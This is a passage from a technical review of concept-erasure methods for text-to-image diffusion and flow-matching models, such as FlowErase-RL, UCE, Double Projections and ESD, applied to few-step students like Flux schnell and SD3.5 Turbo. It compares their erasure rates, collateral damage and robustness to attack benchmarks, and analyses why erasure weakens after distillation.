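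*FlowErase-RL* uses a reward that depends on the picture and trains with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which other researchers developed for language models. The method generates a group of pictures from one prompt, scores each picture, then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then raises the probability of the sampling runs whose pictures scored above average and lowers that of the others, limiting the size of each change. No gradient has to pass through the detector.

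For nudity, the erasure reward is

r = N − 2S + CLIP(x0, c₀).

N and S are the "neutral" and "sensitive" scores from the NSFW-Detection-DL detector, and c₀ is the prompt after GPT-4 has rewritten it without nudity. Suppose two of four pictures score N = 0.9 and S = 0.1, the other two score N = 0.2 and S = 0.8, and the CLIP term is 0.3 for all of them. The rewards are 1.0 and −1.1, which become +1 and −1 after normalisation. If all four pictures earned the same reward, the model would learn nothing from them, so it must sometimes produce a better picture by chance.

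Making a run more likely requires a sampler with probabilities, and Flux's usual sampler has none, because the starting noise determines everything that follows. *FlowErase-RL* builds on Flow-GRPO, a 2025 method by Liu and colleagues, which adds fresh noise at every step. In the notation used here, a step of size Δ becomes

z_next = z − Δ[v + (g²/2σ)·x̂1] + g√Δ·ξ,

where ξ is new Gaussian noise, g is its strength, and x̂1 = z + (1 − σ)v is the predicted noise. The extra term in the brackets removes old noise to make room for the new, so that latents at each noise level keep their original distribution. Each step is now a draw from a Gaussian centred on a point that the network computes, and the program can compare how probable the step is under the old and new weights. The balance between old and new noise is exact only for very small steps. *FlowErase-RL* takes 12 steps and does not discuss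 this error. The paper attributes the choice of 12 to limited GPUs.

Objects and styles need no detector, because their erasure reward is only the CLIP similarity between the picture and the prompt without the concept. A separate reward protects unrelated prompts:

r = CLIP(x0, c′) − 0.5·(1 − cos(x0, x_ref)).

The cosine compares the new picture with a stored reference picture in CLIP's representation space. The program randomly assigns each batch to the erasure reward or the preservation reward. The probability of choosing preservation rises by 0.05 when a running average of the erasure reward goes above 0.7, and falls by 0.05 when that average drops below 0.4.

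On the full I2P set, *FlowErase-RL* reduced NudeNet's count of exposed body parts on Flux schnell from 602 to 53, while EraseAnything left 360 and DVE left 201. The paper reports this as an attack success rate of 8.8%, which is the share of detections that remain (53 of 602), not the share of pictures flagged. The reward did not use NudeNet, so the model can't have learned to fool this detector. Detections rose in one category, male genitalia, from 4 to 11. The CLIP score on harmless prompts rose from 31.33 to 32.57, but training rewarded CLIP similarity directly, so this is weak evidence of better pictures.

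After object erasure, a classifier recognised the erased object 0.8% as often as before, and other objects 98.1% as often. The test prompt was always "an image of a" followed by the object's name, and the training templates included nearly the same phrase, so other wordings could give a different result. An ablation on gas pumps is also hard to interpret. Adding the two-reward scheme reduced recognition from 88.8% of its original level to zero, even though nothing in the preservation reward discourages gas pumps.

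Erasing several objects at once did more damage. With five objects erased, recognition of the others fell to 71.3% of its original level. With ten, the FID rose from 43.55 to 75.07. Erasing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 also worsened the FID considerably, from 34.9 to 56.4. According to the paper, the method needs a lot of computation and reduces the variety of the pictures.

### Merging erasures by distillation

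One way to limit this damage is to erase each concept in a separate copy of the model and then combine the results. *FlowErase-OPD* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses FlowErase-RL to edit 12 copies of Flux schnell, one each for nudity, Van Gogh's style and ten objects. It then combines them through on-policy distillation (OPD), in which one student model learns to imitate the 12 edited copies, called teachers. This distillation doesn't speed up generation, because the student and the teachers all take 12 steps.

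The student, a LoRA on the original model, generates a picture from a prompt for one of the concepts. At every latent along the way, the program compares the student's next step with the step that the matching teacher would take from the same point. Since a step moves the latent by Δ·v, the loss amounts to

L = Σ ½Δ²‖v(z, c) − v_k(z, c)‖²,

where v_k is the velocity from teacher k. This has the same form as the ESD loss and also uses on-policy latents, but the target is the prediction of a model that has already lost the concept. The student therefore needs neither a reward nor a noisy sampler, although its teachers needed both.

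The frozen original model acts as a thirteenth teacher on ordinary COCO captions, with words that name the erased concepts removed. Its share of the training starts at zero, grows to 25%, and then varies between 15% and 30% depending on how far the student is from its teacher on the hardest concept. Training also samples hard concepts more often and gives them more weight in the loss.

| Edit on Flux schnell | Body parts detected on I2P | Detections left, average over I2P and six adversarial sets | Recognition of erased objects, relative to before | FID after nudity erasure |
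|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 602 | 100% | 100% | 21.98 |
| FlowErase-RL, one model per concept | 53 | 8.7% | 0.8% | 21.27 |
| FlowErase-RL, concepts erased together | 168 | 23.8% | 5.5% | 64.74 |
| FlowErase-OPD, 12 concepts in one LoRA | 66 | 6.1% | 0.6% | 21.11 |

Merging kept nearly all of the erasure and avoided most of the damage that joint reward training caused. The last row, however, seems to combine the better figures from two checkpoints. In a separate test of training length, Sun and colleagues report that 11.0% of nudity detections and 5.2% of object recognition remained after 1,000 epochs, and 12.8% and 0.6% after 4,000. The checkpoint at 2,000 epochs comes close to both of the better figures, with 10.6% and 1.2%, so this changes the conclusion little.

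Adding the original model as a teacher without the adaptive weights raised the remaining nudity from 11.3% to 32.6%, and the adaptive weights brought it back down to 11.0%. Sun and colleagues attribute the conflict between the teachers to the many people in COCO captions. They present the weighting as a way to avoid tuning each concept by hand, but they started nudity at four times the sampling weight and three times the loss weight of the other concepts.

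The test erased all ten objects together, leaving none to check for preservation, so the only evidence of preservation comes from COCO prompts. The student also depends on the quality of its teachers. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, where ESD supplied the teachers, the ESD model left 357 of 621 detections and the merged student left 356. One passage describes a test on Flux dev, but its figures for 12 concepts are identical to those for Flux schnell, so the mention of dev is probably a mistake.

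### Solving for new weights

Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which Gandikota and other colleagues published in 2024, finds its edit by solving an equation. It changes a layer that receives the text, a matrix W that multiplies the embedding of each word. Let e be the embedding of the concept's name, e₀ that of an anchor, and p that of any concept to preserve. With W\* for the original matrix, UCE minimises

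‖We − W\*e₀‖² + Σ‖Wp − W\*p‖².

The concept's name should produce what the anchor's name used to produce, and every preserved name should produce what it did before. The solution is

W = (W\*e₀eᵀ + ΣW\*ppᵀ)(eeᵀ + Σppᵀ)⁻¹.

This formula contains only text embeddings and the old weights, so it doesn't depend on the noisy latent, the noise level, the guidance scale, or whether the network predicts noise or velocity. After the edit, whenever the prompt contains the concept's name, the image network receives the anchor's features at every step, whether there are two steps or fifty.

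The two goals can conflict. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues point out that a least-squares solution only minimises the total error, so it can disturb preserved concepts that resemble the erased one. Their Double Projections method forbids such changes. It first finds u, the part of e that is perpendicular to every preserved embedding, and then sets

W = W\* + W\*(e₀ − e)uᵀ/‖u‖².

Since uᵀp = 0, preserved embeddings pass through unchanged. The other projection in the name concerns the anchor, which can be e projected onto the space spanned by several harmless concepts, although the main tests use a single anchor word.

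UCE's sum has no inverse unless the listed concepts span the embedding space, so implementations add a small penalty for changing W. A two-dimensional example shows how the result differs from that of Double Projections. Let W\* leave vectors unchanged, with p = (1, 0), e = (0.6, 0.8) and e₀ = (0.6, 0). With a penalty weight of 0.1, UCE maps e to (0.6, 0.10) and p to (1, −0.06), so a little of the concept remains and the preserved concept shifts. Double Projections maps them to exactly (0.6, 0) and (1, 0), but its guarantee covers only the listed concepts and their linear combinations. If e lies close to the preserved embeddings, u is short, and dividing by its squared length makes the edit large, which can disturb concepts outside the list.

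SPEED (Li et al., 2025) uses the same kind of constraint. It also refines the list of preserved concepts by keeping those that the edit would affect most and adding variations of them.

UCE originally edited cross-attention weights in Stable Diffusion. By the time text reaches those layers, the encoder has added positions and mixed the words together, so the embeddings that the layer receives differ from the ones in the formula. This is how Zhang, Cheng and colleagues explain why Double Projections still lowered recognition of other objects by 2.4 percentage points on Stable Diffusion 1.4, compared with 6.7 for UCE. On Flux they edit the embedding layers of the text encoders, before any mixing takes place. The main results call the model only "FLUX", without a version. A classifier looked for ten kinds of object, each after its own edit:

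| Object and its anchor | Unedited | UCE | Double Projections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golf ball → sphere | 100% | 76% | 1% |
| Gas pump → dispenser | 100% | 73% | 0% |
| Church → temple | 99% | 63% | 12% |
| Garbage truck → bus | 98% | 21% | 0% |
| Tench (a fish) → cucumber | 89% | 6% | 0% |
| Average of the other five | 84% | 0% | 0% |

UCE's failures may be partly because its official program replaces only the last token of a name. "Golf ball" becomes "golf sphere", and the model still draws a golf ball. "Gas dispenser" could fail in the same way. In one test on Stable Diffusion 1.4, replacing every token reduced what remained after UCE from 12% to 2%. This can't explain the failure on "church", which is a single word, but the replacement, a temple, may look too much like a church. Double Projections also left more of "church" than of any other concept.

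Recognition of the other nine objects fell by 2.2 points on average with UCE and 0.6 with Double Projections. (The paper's text gives UCE's loss as 23.9%, but that figure is the average recognition of the erased objects.) LPIPS on the other nine objects was 0.118 for UCE and 0.058 for Double Projections, so Double Projections also changed the pictures less.

These tests include the object's name in the prompt, which suits an edit to that name's embedding. Nudity is harder because it can appear without a telltale word in the prompt. On Flux dev, UCE barely reduced nudity in the GEM tests but removed most of it in the DVE tests, where it also greatly lowered the CLIP score.

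### What each method asks for

| Method | What it needs | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Minimalist erasure | gradients through every sampling step | training time, which grows with the step count; reliable removal of small objects |
| EraseFlow | complete paths from an anchor prompt | any check on whether the pictures are good |
| FlowErase-RL | a detector or CLIP as reward, a randomised sampler, many generated pictures | computing time, variety, and whatever the reward fails to notice |
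| FlowErase-OPD | an already erased teacher for each concept | the cost of training all the teachers first |
| UCE, SPEED, Double Projections | text embeddings and a few seconds of computation | control over concepts that appear without their names |

These methods have no strength η for built-in guidance to multiply by ω, so they avoid the calibration problem that ESD has on Flux dev. Those that train on sampling runs still depend on the sampler's settings. For Flux schnell, *FlowErase-RL* and Sun and colleagues report only 12-step results, and an edit that worked over 12 steps may behave differently over the usual four. Text-layer edits avoid this problem but leave the image network fully able to draw the concept. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can also undo an edit to Flux's text encoders, CLIP and T5, by loading the original public copies.

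## How well standard erasure works on few-step models

Standard erasure methods leave much of the concept in place in the few-step flow-matching students SD3.5 Turbo and Flux schnell. In few-step students that predict noise, they often remove the concept but damage unrelated images. The first failure is easy to overstate because a student may produce more of the concept than its teacher even before erasure.

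### Students and teachers before erasure

Ziv and Sharif compared two students with their known teachers on the NSFW-1k prompts, generating five pictures per prompt. They also tested Flux schnell.

| Model | NudeNet | NudeNet, any of five | SD-Checker | SD-Checker, any of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Large (teacher) | 24.3% | 52.4% | 54.2% | 81.5% |
| SD3.5 Turbo (student) | 32.3% | 58.7% | 66.5% | 86.7% |
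| Flux dev (teacher) | 25.6% | 55.7% | 61.1% | 85.7% |
| Flux SCFM (student) | 32.8% | 63.9% | 70.7% | 90.2% |
| Flux schnell | 23.5% | 51.9% | 56.2% | 80.2% |

NudeNet flagged 33% more pictures from SD3.5 Turbo than from its teacher, and 28% more from Flux SCFM than from Flux dev. The difference is larger among the most explicit pictures, as measured by SD-Checker's highest similarity to any unsafe concept. Of the SD3.5 pictures that scored above 0.25, 77% came from Turbo.

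The Flux models differed in guidance scale as well as distillation, with Flux SCFM run at 5 and Flux dev at 3.5. Stronger guidance makes a model follow an explicit prompt more closely, so some of the extra nudity may come from the higher guidance scale rather than the distillation. The training photographs are a less likely source because Ziv and Sharif used only those with a low score for unsafe content.

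Flux schnell had lower rates than Flux dev on all four measures, but this is not a clear counterexample, because Flux dev may not be Flux schnell's teacher.

On the violence prompts of T2I-RiskyPrompt, a safety benchmark, the student was safer than its teacher in the SD3.5 family but less safe in the Flux family. The Q16 detector flagged 62.3% of pictures from SD3.5 Large and 56.4% from its student, Turbo. In the Flux family, it flagged 54.6% of pictures from the teacher and 59.7% from the student.

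Patel and colleagues distilled Stable Diffusion 1.5 into a latent consistency model and found almost no difference in nudity between the two. On I2P, NudeNet detected 291 exposed body parts in the teacher's images and 290 in the student's, though I2P may miss a difference that appears only with explicit prompts. The student also followed prompts less closely, with a CLIP score of 0.302 against the teacher's 0.317. Elsewhere in the paper, Patel and colleagues report more detections in a few-step student than in its base model. Ziv and Sharif found that distillation increased nudity on explicit prompts in both pairs they tested, but these results do not establish a general rule.

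### Fewer steps with the same weights

Reducing the number of steps usually raises the rate of unsafe images, even when the weights stay the same. Ziv and Sharif generated 200 pictures at each step count from a single prompt for an erotic photograph, reusing the same starting noise. They measured the CLIP similarity between each picture and the word "nudity". For Flux dev, the average rose from 0.239 at 50 steps to 0.261 at 8. For SD3.5 Turbo, it rose from 0.231 at 8 steps to 0.248 at a single step.

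They then ran the NSFW-1k prompts on the two teachers, with and without erasure, at the default number of steps and at 16.

| Model | Default steps | NudeNet at default | NudeNet at 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Large | 28 | 24.3% | 24.9% |
| SD3.5 Large after ESD | 28 | 8.2% | 8.6% |
| Flux dev | 50 | 25.6% | 28.1% |
| Flux dev after EraseAnything | 50 | 8.2% | 10.0% |

Counting SD-Checker and the any-of-five measures, 14 of the 16 rates went up. Some of the changes are tiny, such as the rise on SD3.5 Large of about 30 pictures in 5,000, which could be chance. The largest relative rise in the NudeNet rate, 23%, was on the erased Flux dev, so a test at 50 steps would overstate the protection for someone who generates pictures in 16 steps.

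Step count explains only part of the gap between teachers and students, at least over the range tested. Cutting SD3.5 Large to 16 steps raised its rate by 0.6 percentage points, while its student's rate is 8 points higher. For Flux dev, the cut added 2.5 points, and the student's rate is 7.2 points higher. Ziv and Sharif chose 16 steps because the teachers still produce coherent pictures at that count, so the test cannot show what a teacher's rate would be at the four steps a student uses.

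### Erasing nudity from flow-matching students

A student that starts with more nudity can end with more of it even if erasure works equally well. A fairer comparison uses the relative reduction,

reduction = 1 − (unsafe rate after erasure) / (unsafe rate before erasure).

The table gives the NudeNet rates that Ziv and Sharif published for NSFW-1k after each edit. The relative reductions in brackets are calculated from those rates. For ESD on SD3.5 Turbo, the reduction is 1 − 0.1504/0.3232, or 53%.

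| Method | SD3.5 Large | SD3.5 Turbo | Flux dev | Flux SCFM | Flux schnell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 32.3% | 25.6% | 32.8% | 23.5% |
| ESD | 8.2% (66%) | 15.0% (53%) | 5.7% (78%) | 8.4% (74%) | 17.9% (24%) |
| EraseAnything | 14.8% (39%) | 29.9% (7%) | 8.2% (68%) | 16.3% (50%) | 16.1% (32%) |
| UCE | 18.5% (24%) | 22.5% (30%) | 21.1% (18%) | 27.8% (15%) | 18.2% (22%) |
| SPEED | 22.4% (8%) | 28.9% (10%) | 22.8% (11%) | 30.8% (6%) | 21.0% (10%) |

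After every edit, the student produced more nudity than its teacher did after the same edit. Ziv and Sharif conclude from such rates that it is harder to erase concepts from few-step models. The relative reductions support this in both families for ESD and EraseAnything, the two methods that fine-tune the image network. The effect ranges from 4 percentage points for ESD on the Flux pair to 32 for EraseAnything on the SD3.5 pair. Ziv and Sharif do not report how much results vary across repeated training runs, so the 4-point difference may not be meaningful.

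Part of the remaining gap between student and teacher existed before erasure. After ESD, the nudity rate was 15.0% for SD3.5 Turbo and 8.2% for its teacher. If ESD had reduced the student's rate by the same fraction as the teacher's, the student would have ended at 10.9%. So 2.7 points of the 6.8-point gap come from the student's higher starting rate and 4.1 from weaker erasure. For the Flux pair, 1.6 points of the 2.7-point gap come from the starting rate.

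UCE and SPEED, which edit only the text layers, were not consistently worse on students than on their teachers. Both did slightly better on SD3.5 Turbo than on its teacher and slightly worse on Flux SCFM. However, they removed little from any of the models.

SD-Checker makes every method look weaker, but it preserves the main pattern:

| Relative reduction, SD-Checker | SD3.5 Large | SD3.5 Turbo | Flux dev | Flux SCFM | Flux schnell |
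|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 28% | 14% | 47% | 35% | 16% |
| EraseAnything | 13% | 0.3% | 25% | 21% | 6% |
| UCE | 14% | 13% | 7% | 6% | 12% |
| SPEED | 5% | 4% | 2% | 3% | 5% |

UCE's advantage on SD3.5 Turbo disappears here, while the gap for ESD on the Flux pair grows from 4 points to 12. The claim that students are harder to erase therefore holds on both detectors for the two fine-tuning methods, but not for edits to the text layers. A developer deciding whether to release a student still needs to know the unsafe rate itself, because users will see the remaining nudity whatever its source.

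ESD had the most trouble erasing concepts from Flux schnell, and it also damaged that model the most. The model's HPSv2 score fell from 0.2909 to 0.2796 at four steps and from 0.2886 to 0.2704 at one. On the other four models, ESD changed the four-step or default score by less than 0.003. EraseAnything lowered the score of SD3.5 Turbo by 0.012 and that of its teacher by 0.008, even though it erased much less from Turbo.

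These results depend partly on the settings Ziv and Sharif chose, which aimed for strong erasure that spared harmless pictures. A model that breaks easily may therefore have received a milder edit. Results also vary with the prompts. In the minimalist erasure tests described earlier, ESD removed about two-thirds of the nudity from Flux schnell on ordinary prompts but only about a quarter on I2P.

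### Milder prompts, violence and attacks

Ziv and Sharif also ran the edited students on I2P, on the violence prompts and on two sets of adversarial prompts. They checked the images from the violence prompts with Q16 and the rest with NudeNet.

| Student and prompts | None | ESD | EraseAnything | UCE | SPEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Turbo, I2P | 4.5% | 1.8% | 4.7% | 3.4% | 3.9% |
| Flux schnell, I2P | 4.3% | 2.7% | 4.0% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
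| Flux SCFM, I2P | 6.3% | 1.8% | 3.9% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| SD3.5 Turbo, violence | 56.4% | 51.5% | 43.2% | 52.9% | 54.7% |
| Flux schnell, violence | 59.7% | 53.7% | 35.6% | 55.2% | 57.3% |
| Flux SCFM, violence | 59.7% | 52.9% | 50.5% | 55.3% | 57.3% |
| SD3.5 Turbo, Ring-A-Bell | 72.6% | 19.5% | 72.9% | 61.1% | 63.8% |
| Flux schnell, Ring-A-Bell | 84.7% | 70.4% | 80.1% | 70.2% | 67.8% |
| Flux SCFM, Ring-A-Bell | 83.8% | 41.5% | 52.6% | 70.6% | 71.2% |
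| SD3.5 Turbo, UnlearnDiffAtk | 94.1% | 70.6% | 85.3% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Flux schnell, UnlearnDiffAtk | 87.9% | 75.8% | 84.8% | 81.8% | 84.8% |
| Flux SCFM, UnlearnDiffAtk | 90.9% | 54.5% | 72.7% | 79.5% | 88.6% |

ESD was the best of the four methods on I2P for all three students, but it removed no more than 11% of violence from any of them. "Violence" covers many different scenes. EraseAnything was the best on violence for all three students, although it lowered the HPSv2 score of SD3.5 Turbo from 0.2874 to 0.2632. A developer therefore cannot assume that the best method for nudity will also be the best for another concept.

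Most edits left the students highly vulnerable to attack. The exception was ESD on SD3.5 Turbo, which cut the Ring-A-Bell rate by 73%, a larger cut than on ordinary explicit prompts, but still failed on 70.6% of the UnlearnDiffAtk prompts. The UnlearnDiffAtk rates all match fractions with denominators of 33, 34 or 44, which suggests only a few dozen prompts per model. If so, a single prompt would change a rate by two or three points. Ziv and Sharif did not run either attack on the erased teachers, so the results show how much nudity remains in the students' images but not whether the teachers would resist better. DICE, their own method for few-step models, had the lowest rate in every attack test, but its rates still ranged from 12% to 50%.

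### Nudity in students that predict noise

Patel and colleagues tested erasure on SD Turbo and on DreamShaper LCM v8, a latent consistency model, both at four steps without outside guidance. Across I2P and five sets of prompts from published attacks, NudeNet counted a total of 876 exposed body parts for the unedited SD Turbo and 3,120 for DreamShaper LCM. They used LPIPS to measure how much erasure changed the images generated from 1,000 harmless prompts.

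| Method | SD Turbo, detections removed | SD Turbo, LPIPS | DreamShaper LCM, detections removed | DreamShaper LCM, LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 22% | 0.05 | 70% | 0.18 |
| ESD-u | 96% | 0.48 | 79% | 0.27 |
| ESD on all layers | 68% | 0.09 | 93% | 0.29 |
| UCE | 39% | 0.08 | 70% | 0.19 |
| Concept ablation | 28% | 0.34 | 95% | 0.34 |
| FADE (fine-grained) | 83% | 0.11 | 98% | 0.41 |
| SAFREE | 50% | 0.06 | 3% | 0.34 |
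| DUO | 89% | 0.08 | 90% | 0.05 |
| SafetyDPO | 98% | 0.14 | 93% | 0.10 |

SAFREE changes the prompt's representation during sampling without changing the model's weights. FADE here refers to the fine-grained method, not the adversarial one. DUO and SafetyDPO train the model on pairs of images, one with nudity and one without, so that it learns to prefer the one without.

Neither of the two original ESD variants works well on SD Turbo. ESD-x (cross-attention only) barely changes harmless pictures but leaves 78% of the detections. ESD-u (all other layers) removes nearly all detections, but does so by changing everything the model generates. Its LPIPS of 0.48 is the highest in the table, and the CLIP score on harmless prompts falls from 0.313 to 0.259, so the pictures match their prompts much less closely.

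ESD on all layers erased less than ESD-u and changed harmless pictures far less, which is odd because it trains every weight that ESD-u trains, plus cross-attention. This suggests that results on SD Turbo are sensitive to the details of training, and that a single run is weak evidence of what a variant can do.

DreamShaper LCM is not obviously resistant to ESD. On I2P alone, ESD-u lowered its count from 744 to 129, an 83% drop, the same as Gandikota and colleagues reported for the much slower Stable Diffusion 1.4. Patel and colleagues did not run ESD on the slow version of DreamShaper, so the match is only suggestive. Collateral change is the clearer problem, since every version of ESD in the table gave DreamShaper LCM an LPIPS of at least 0.18.

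Patel and colleagues argue that preference methods designed for slower models transfer poorly to few-step students. Their results on erasing nudity give this only limited support. DUO and SafetyDPO removed 89–98% of detections with moderate changes to harmless pictures, while Patel and colleagues' own method, CePU, removed 96–99%.

### How the residual rate depends on the search

How much remaining nudity an attacker finds also depends on how long they search. Mansi, Marzari and Leofante (2026), in *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, erased sexual content from SD Turbo with ESD, UCE and the training-free method TraSCE. They then ran three published attacks with budgets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries, with five random seeds per budget.

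| SD Turbo after | Success rate, 100 queries | Success rate, 10,000 queries | Highest seed, 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0% | 8% | 20% |
| UCE | 0% | 65% | 80% |
| TraSCE | 0% | 60% | 80% |

With 100 queries, all three edits appear perfect. With 10,000, ESD performs far better than the other two, and none of the three rates has levelled off. A low residual rate from a short search is therefore weak evidence that the concept is gone, and it can hide large differences between methods.

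Mansi and colleagues instead propose a certificate, which is a statistical upper bound on the probability that the concept reappears when someone varies its text embedding within set limits. Across six erasure methods and two image models, their bounds exceeded the usual attack success rates by 16.2% on average. Some excess is inevitable because the bound allows for sampling error and classifier mistakes. The difference therefore shows how much leakage the tests could not rule out, and the actual leakage may be lower.

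### Celebrities and objects

Damage to neighbouring concepts is easiest to see when the target is a single person or object. Patel and colleagues erased Angelina Jolie from DreamShaper LCM v8 and checked whether a face recogniser still identified her and four other celebrities. They also erased ten kinds of object, one at a time, and averaged the results.

| Method | Angelina Jolie recognised | Other celebrities recognised | Erased object recognised | Other objects recognised |
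|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 68% | 64% | 62% |
| ESD-u | 0% | 2% | 1% | 37% |
| UCE | 0% | 26% | 7% | 58% |
| Concept ablation | 0% | 13% | 2% | 16% |
| FADE (fine-grained) | 0% | 23% | 0% | 59% |
| SAFREE | 0% | 45% | 21% | 41% |

Every method removed Jolie completely, but they also suppressed other celebrities. The recogniser identified the others in only 2% of pictures after ESD-u and 20% after ESD-x, the gentler variant. Erasing Brad Pitt gave similar results, with rates of 7% after ESD-u and 21% after ESD-x.

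For objects, UCE and FADE preserved the other classes much better than ESD-u did. UCE's published average LPIPS of 0.29 is doubtful, because five of the ten values behind it match values listed for concept ablation or ESD-u to four decimal places, which looks like a copying error. If correct, the average would suggest that UCE still changed pictures of the other classes a great deal.

ESD-u erased objects more thoroughly on the distilled DreamShaper LCM than in the original ESD experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but it also did about twice as much damage to other objects. It lowered recognition of the erased object by 98%, compared with 84% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and of other objects by 41%, compared with 19%. The comparison is rough because training settings and prompts differed, so distillation may not be the cause.

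## Why the objective weakens in few-step students

ESD and EraseAnything remove a smaller share of nudity from few-step flow-matching students than from slower models. To find out why, Ziv and Sharif compared the gradients, sensitivity and concept directions of the two kinds of model. They call these experiments diagnostic because the measurements show how students differ from slower models but not which difference weakens erasure. Patel and colleagues propose a separate explanation for students made by consistency distillation and support it mostly with algebra.

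### Conflict between speed and erasure

Distillation and erasure both change the weights, so each could undo the other's effects. Let g_e be the gradient of the ESD loss and g_d the gradient of the distillation loss. An erasure step of small size s moves the weights by −s·g_e, which changes the distillation loss by about −s(g_e·g_d). If the gradients point in opposite directions (a cosine of −1), every erasure step makes the model worse at generating images in few steps. If they are at right angles (a cosine of 0), small erasure steps barely affect the distillation loss.

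Ziv and Sharif ran the first eighth of SCFM distillation, about 20,000 images, on Flux dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Every eight steps, they also computed the ESD gradient for "nudity" on the same LoRA weights and at the same noise level, without applying it. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the cosine similarity between the SCFM and ESD gradients.

| Noise level σ | Flux dev | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large |
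|---|---|---|
| 0.66–1.00 | −0.002 ± 0.042 | +0.011 ± 0.081 |
| 0.33–0.66 | −0.016 ± 0.095 | −0.015 ± 0.074 |
| 0–0.33 | −0.004 ± 0.044 | +0.003 ± 0.052 |

All six mean cosines lie within 0.016 of zero, so the gradients show no sign of consistent conflict. But a small cosine is weak evidence, because vectors with many entries are nearly always close to perpendicular. Two random vectors with 100 million entries typically have a cosine of about 0.0001. The standard deviations here are hundreds of times larger, so some pairs of gradients did point in slightly similar or slightly opposing directions, and these cancelled out in the mean.

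The test also leaves out the students from which concepts are hardest to erase. Ziv and Sharif chose SCFM because adversarial distillation takes too many resources to repeat, and the SCFM student loses the least under ESD. Developers also usually erase a concept after distillation, when g_d should be close to zero, so its angle to g_e means little. The damage then depends on how quickly the model's behaviour degrades as its weights move away from their trained values.

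### Sensitivity to small changes

One way to measure this fragility is a local Lipschitz constant, which is the largest ratio of output change to input change near a given point. Nobody can check every possible change to a latent, so Ziv and Sharif tried a handful of random ones, ξ₁, ξ₂ and so on, and kept the largest ratio:

L = max over i of ‖v(z + ξ_i, ∅) − v(z, ∅)‖ / ‖ξ_i‖.

They averaged L over 500 noised photographs. To measure sensitivity to the weights, they left z unchanged and added small random changes to every weight matrix, scaled to that matrix's size. They then divided each few-step model's result by that of a slower model from the same family.

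| Few-step model | Slower model | Ratio for changes to the latent | Ratio for changes to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux SCFM | Flux dev | 1.01 | 1.07 |
| SD3.5 Turbo | SD3.5 Large | 1.81 | 2.32 |
| Flux schnell | Flux dev | 4.78 | 4.37 |

The same small change to a latent therefore moves Flux schnell's velocity nearly five times as far as Flux dev's. The ratio does not depend much on the settings. It stayed between 4.7 and 4.8 when Ziv and Sharif tried 4, 8 or 16 random changes, and fell to 3.7 when each change was 1% of the latent's length.

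The few-step models were most sensitive near pure noise, while the slower models showed the opposite trend. The definition of velocity suggests why. At σ = 1, v equals z − x̂0, where x̂0 is the estimated clean picture. A slow model's estimate at this point is a blur that hardly depends on the noise, so v changes by about as much as z does, and L is close to 1. A one-step model has to turn different noise into different finished pictures, so x̂0 must change with z as well. At low noise, a slow model treats a random change ξ as extra noise to remove. Its x̂0 stays the same, and since v = (z − x̂0)/σ, the velocity changes by ξ/σ, which is ten times ξ at σ = 0.1. (This explanation is derived from the formulas and is not a published result.)

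If this explanation is right, a model that can generate an image in one step will also be highly sensitive near pure noise, and better distillation would not remove that sensitivity. The image-quality scores fit this explanation. With a single step, the unedited Flux schnell scores 0.289 on HPSv2, SD3.5 Turbo 0.255 and Flux SCFM 0.220, and the three models rank in the same order by sensitivity.

The measurement has three weak points. It uses random changes to the weights, whereas erasure makes a specific change. It also uses only the null prompt, and distillation does not train the null prediction in these students, so the prediction for a real prompt could be steadier. Finally, Ziv and Sharif drew the noise levels from each model's sampling schedule. A four-step schedule and a 50-step schedule contain different levels, so part of the ratio may come from measuring the models at different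 noise levels.

It is also unclear why sensitivity would leave more of the concept in the model. If a small change to the weights moves the velocity further, the edited model should reach the ESD target sooner. Sensitivity more directly explains unstable training and damage to harmless pictures. It could still weaken erasure indirectly if tuning the edit to protect harmless pictures made it milder in sensitive models. They also tried ReFlux, an attack that trains a LoRA to bring an erased concept back, but it hardly raised unsafe rates in few-step models. They suspect that the properties that hinder erasure also hinder this reverse training, but they give no figures.

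### A changed concept direction

The ESD loss pushes the edited prediction along −δ, where δ is the model's own concept direction. Ziv and Sharif compared each student's δ for "nudity" with the slower model's, using the same noised photographs for both.

| Few-step model | Slower model | Cosine between the two directions | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux SCFM | Flux dev | 0.64 | 50° |
| SD3.5 Turbo | SD3.5 Large | 0.30 | 73° |
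| Flux schnell | Flux dev | 0.07 | 86° |

For SD3.5 Turbo, a push of length 1 along −δ moves the prediction 0.30 against the teacher's concept direction and 0.95 perpendicular to it. For Flux schnell, almost all of the push is perpendicular to Flux dev's concept direction.

Ziv and Sharif attribute the rotation to how distillation treats the two predictions that make up δ. The student always receives a caption during training, so the loss directly trains v(c) to match the teacher's guided output. No loss term covers v(∅). It still changes, because both predictions come from the same weights, but nothing keeps it consistent with v(c). In the latent consistency distillation loss that Luo and colleagues use, the student also receives only captions, and the null prompt appears only in the teacher's guided step.

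Writing v_T and δ_T for the teacher's unguided prediction and concept direction, and e_c and e_∅ for the student's departures from what the teacher's formula gives, we have

v(c) = v_T(∅) + ω·δ_T + e_c,

v(∅) = v_T(∅) + e_∅,

δ = ω·δ_T + (e_c − e_∅).

If both predictions drifted in the same way, the changes would cancel, but even a small mismatch matters because δ is the short difference between two long vectors. Flux SCFM's δ is 90 long on average and has a cosine of 0.64 with Flux dev's direction, so its component along that direction is about 58 and its perpendicular component is about 69. Flux SCFM's velocities are mostly between 670 and 760 long, so a mismatch of about 10% of a velocity's length is enough to turn δ by 50°.

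Ziv and Sharif name built-in guidance as a main cause of the damage to δ, but in the formula ω·δ_T, guidance lengthens δ without rotating it. In their measurements, raising the guidance scale of Flux dev from 1 to 3.5 raised the cosine between its δ and Flux schnell's only from 0.055 to 0.068. If guidance had caused the rotation, matching the two models' guidance more closely should have raised the cosine much more.

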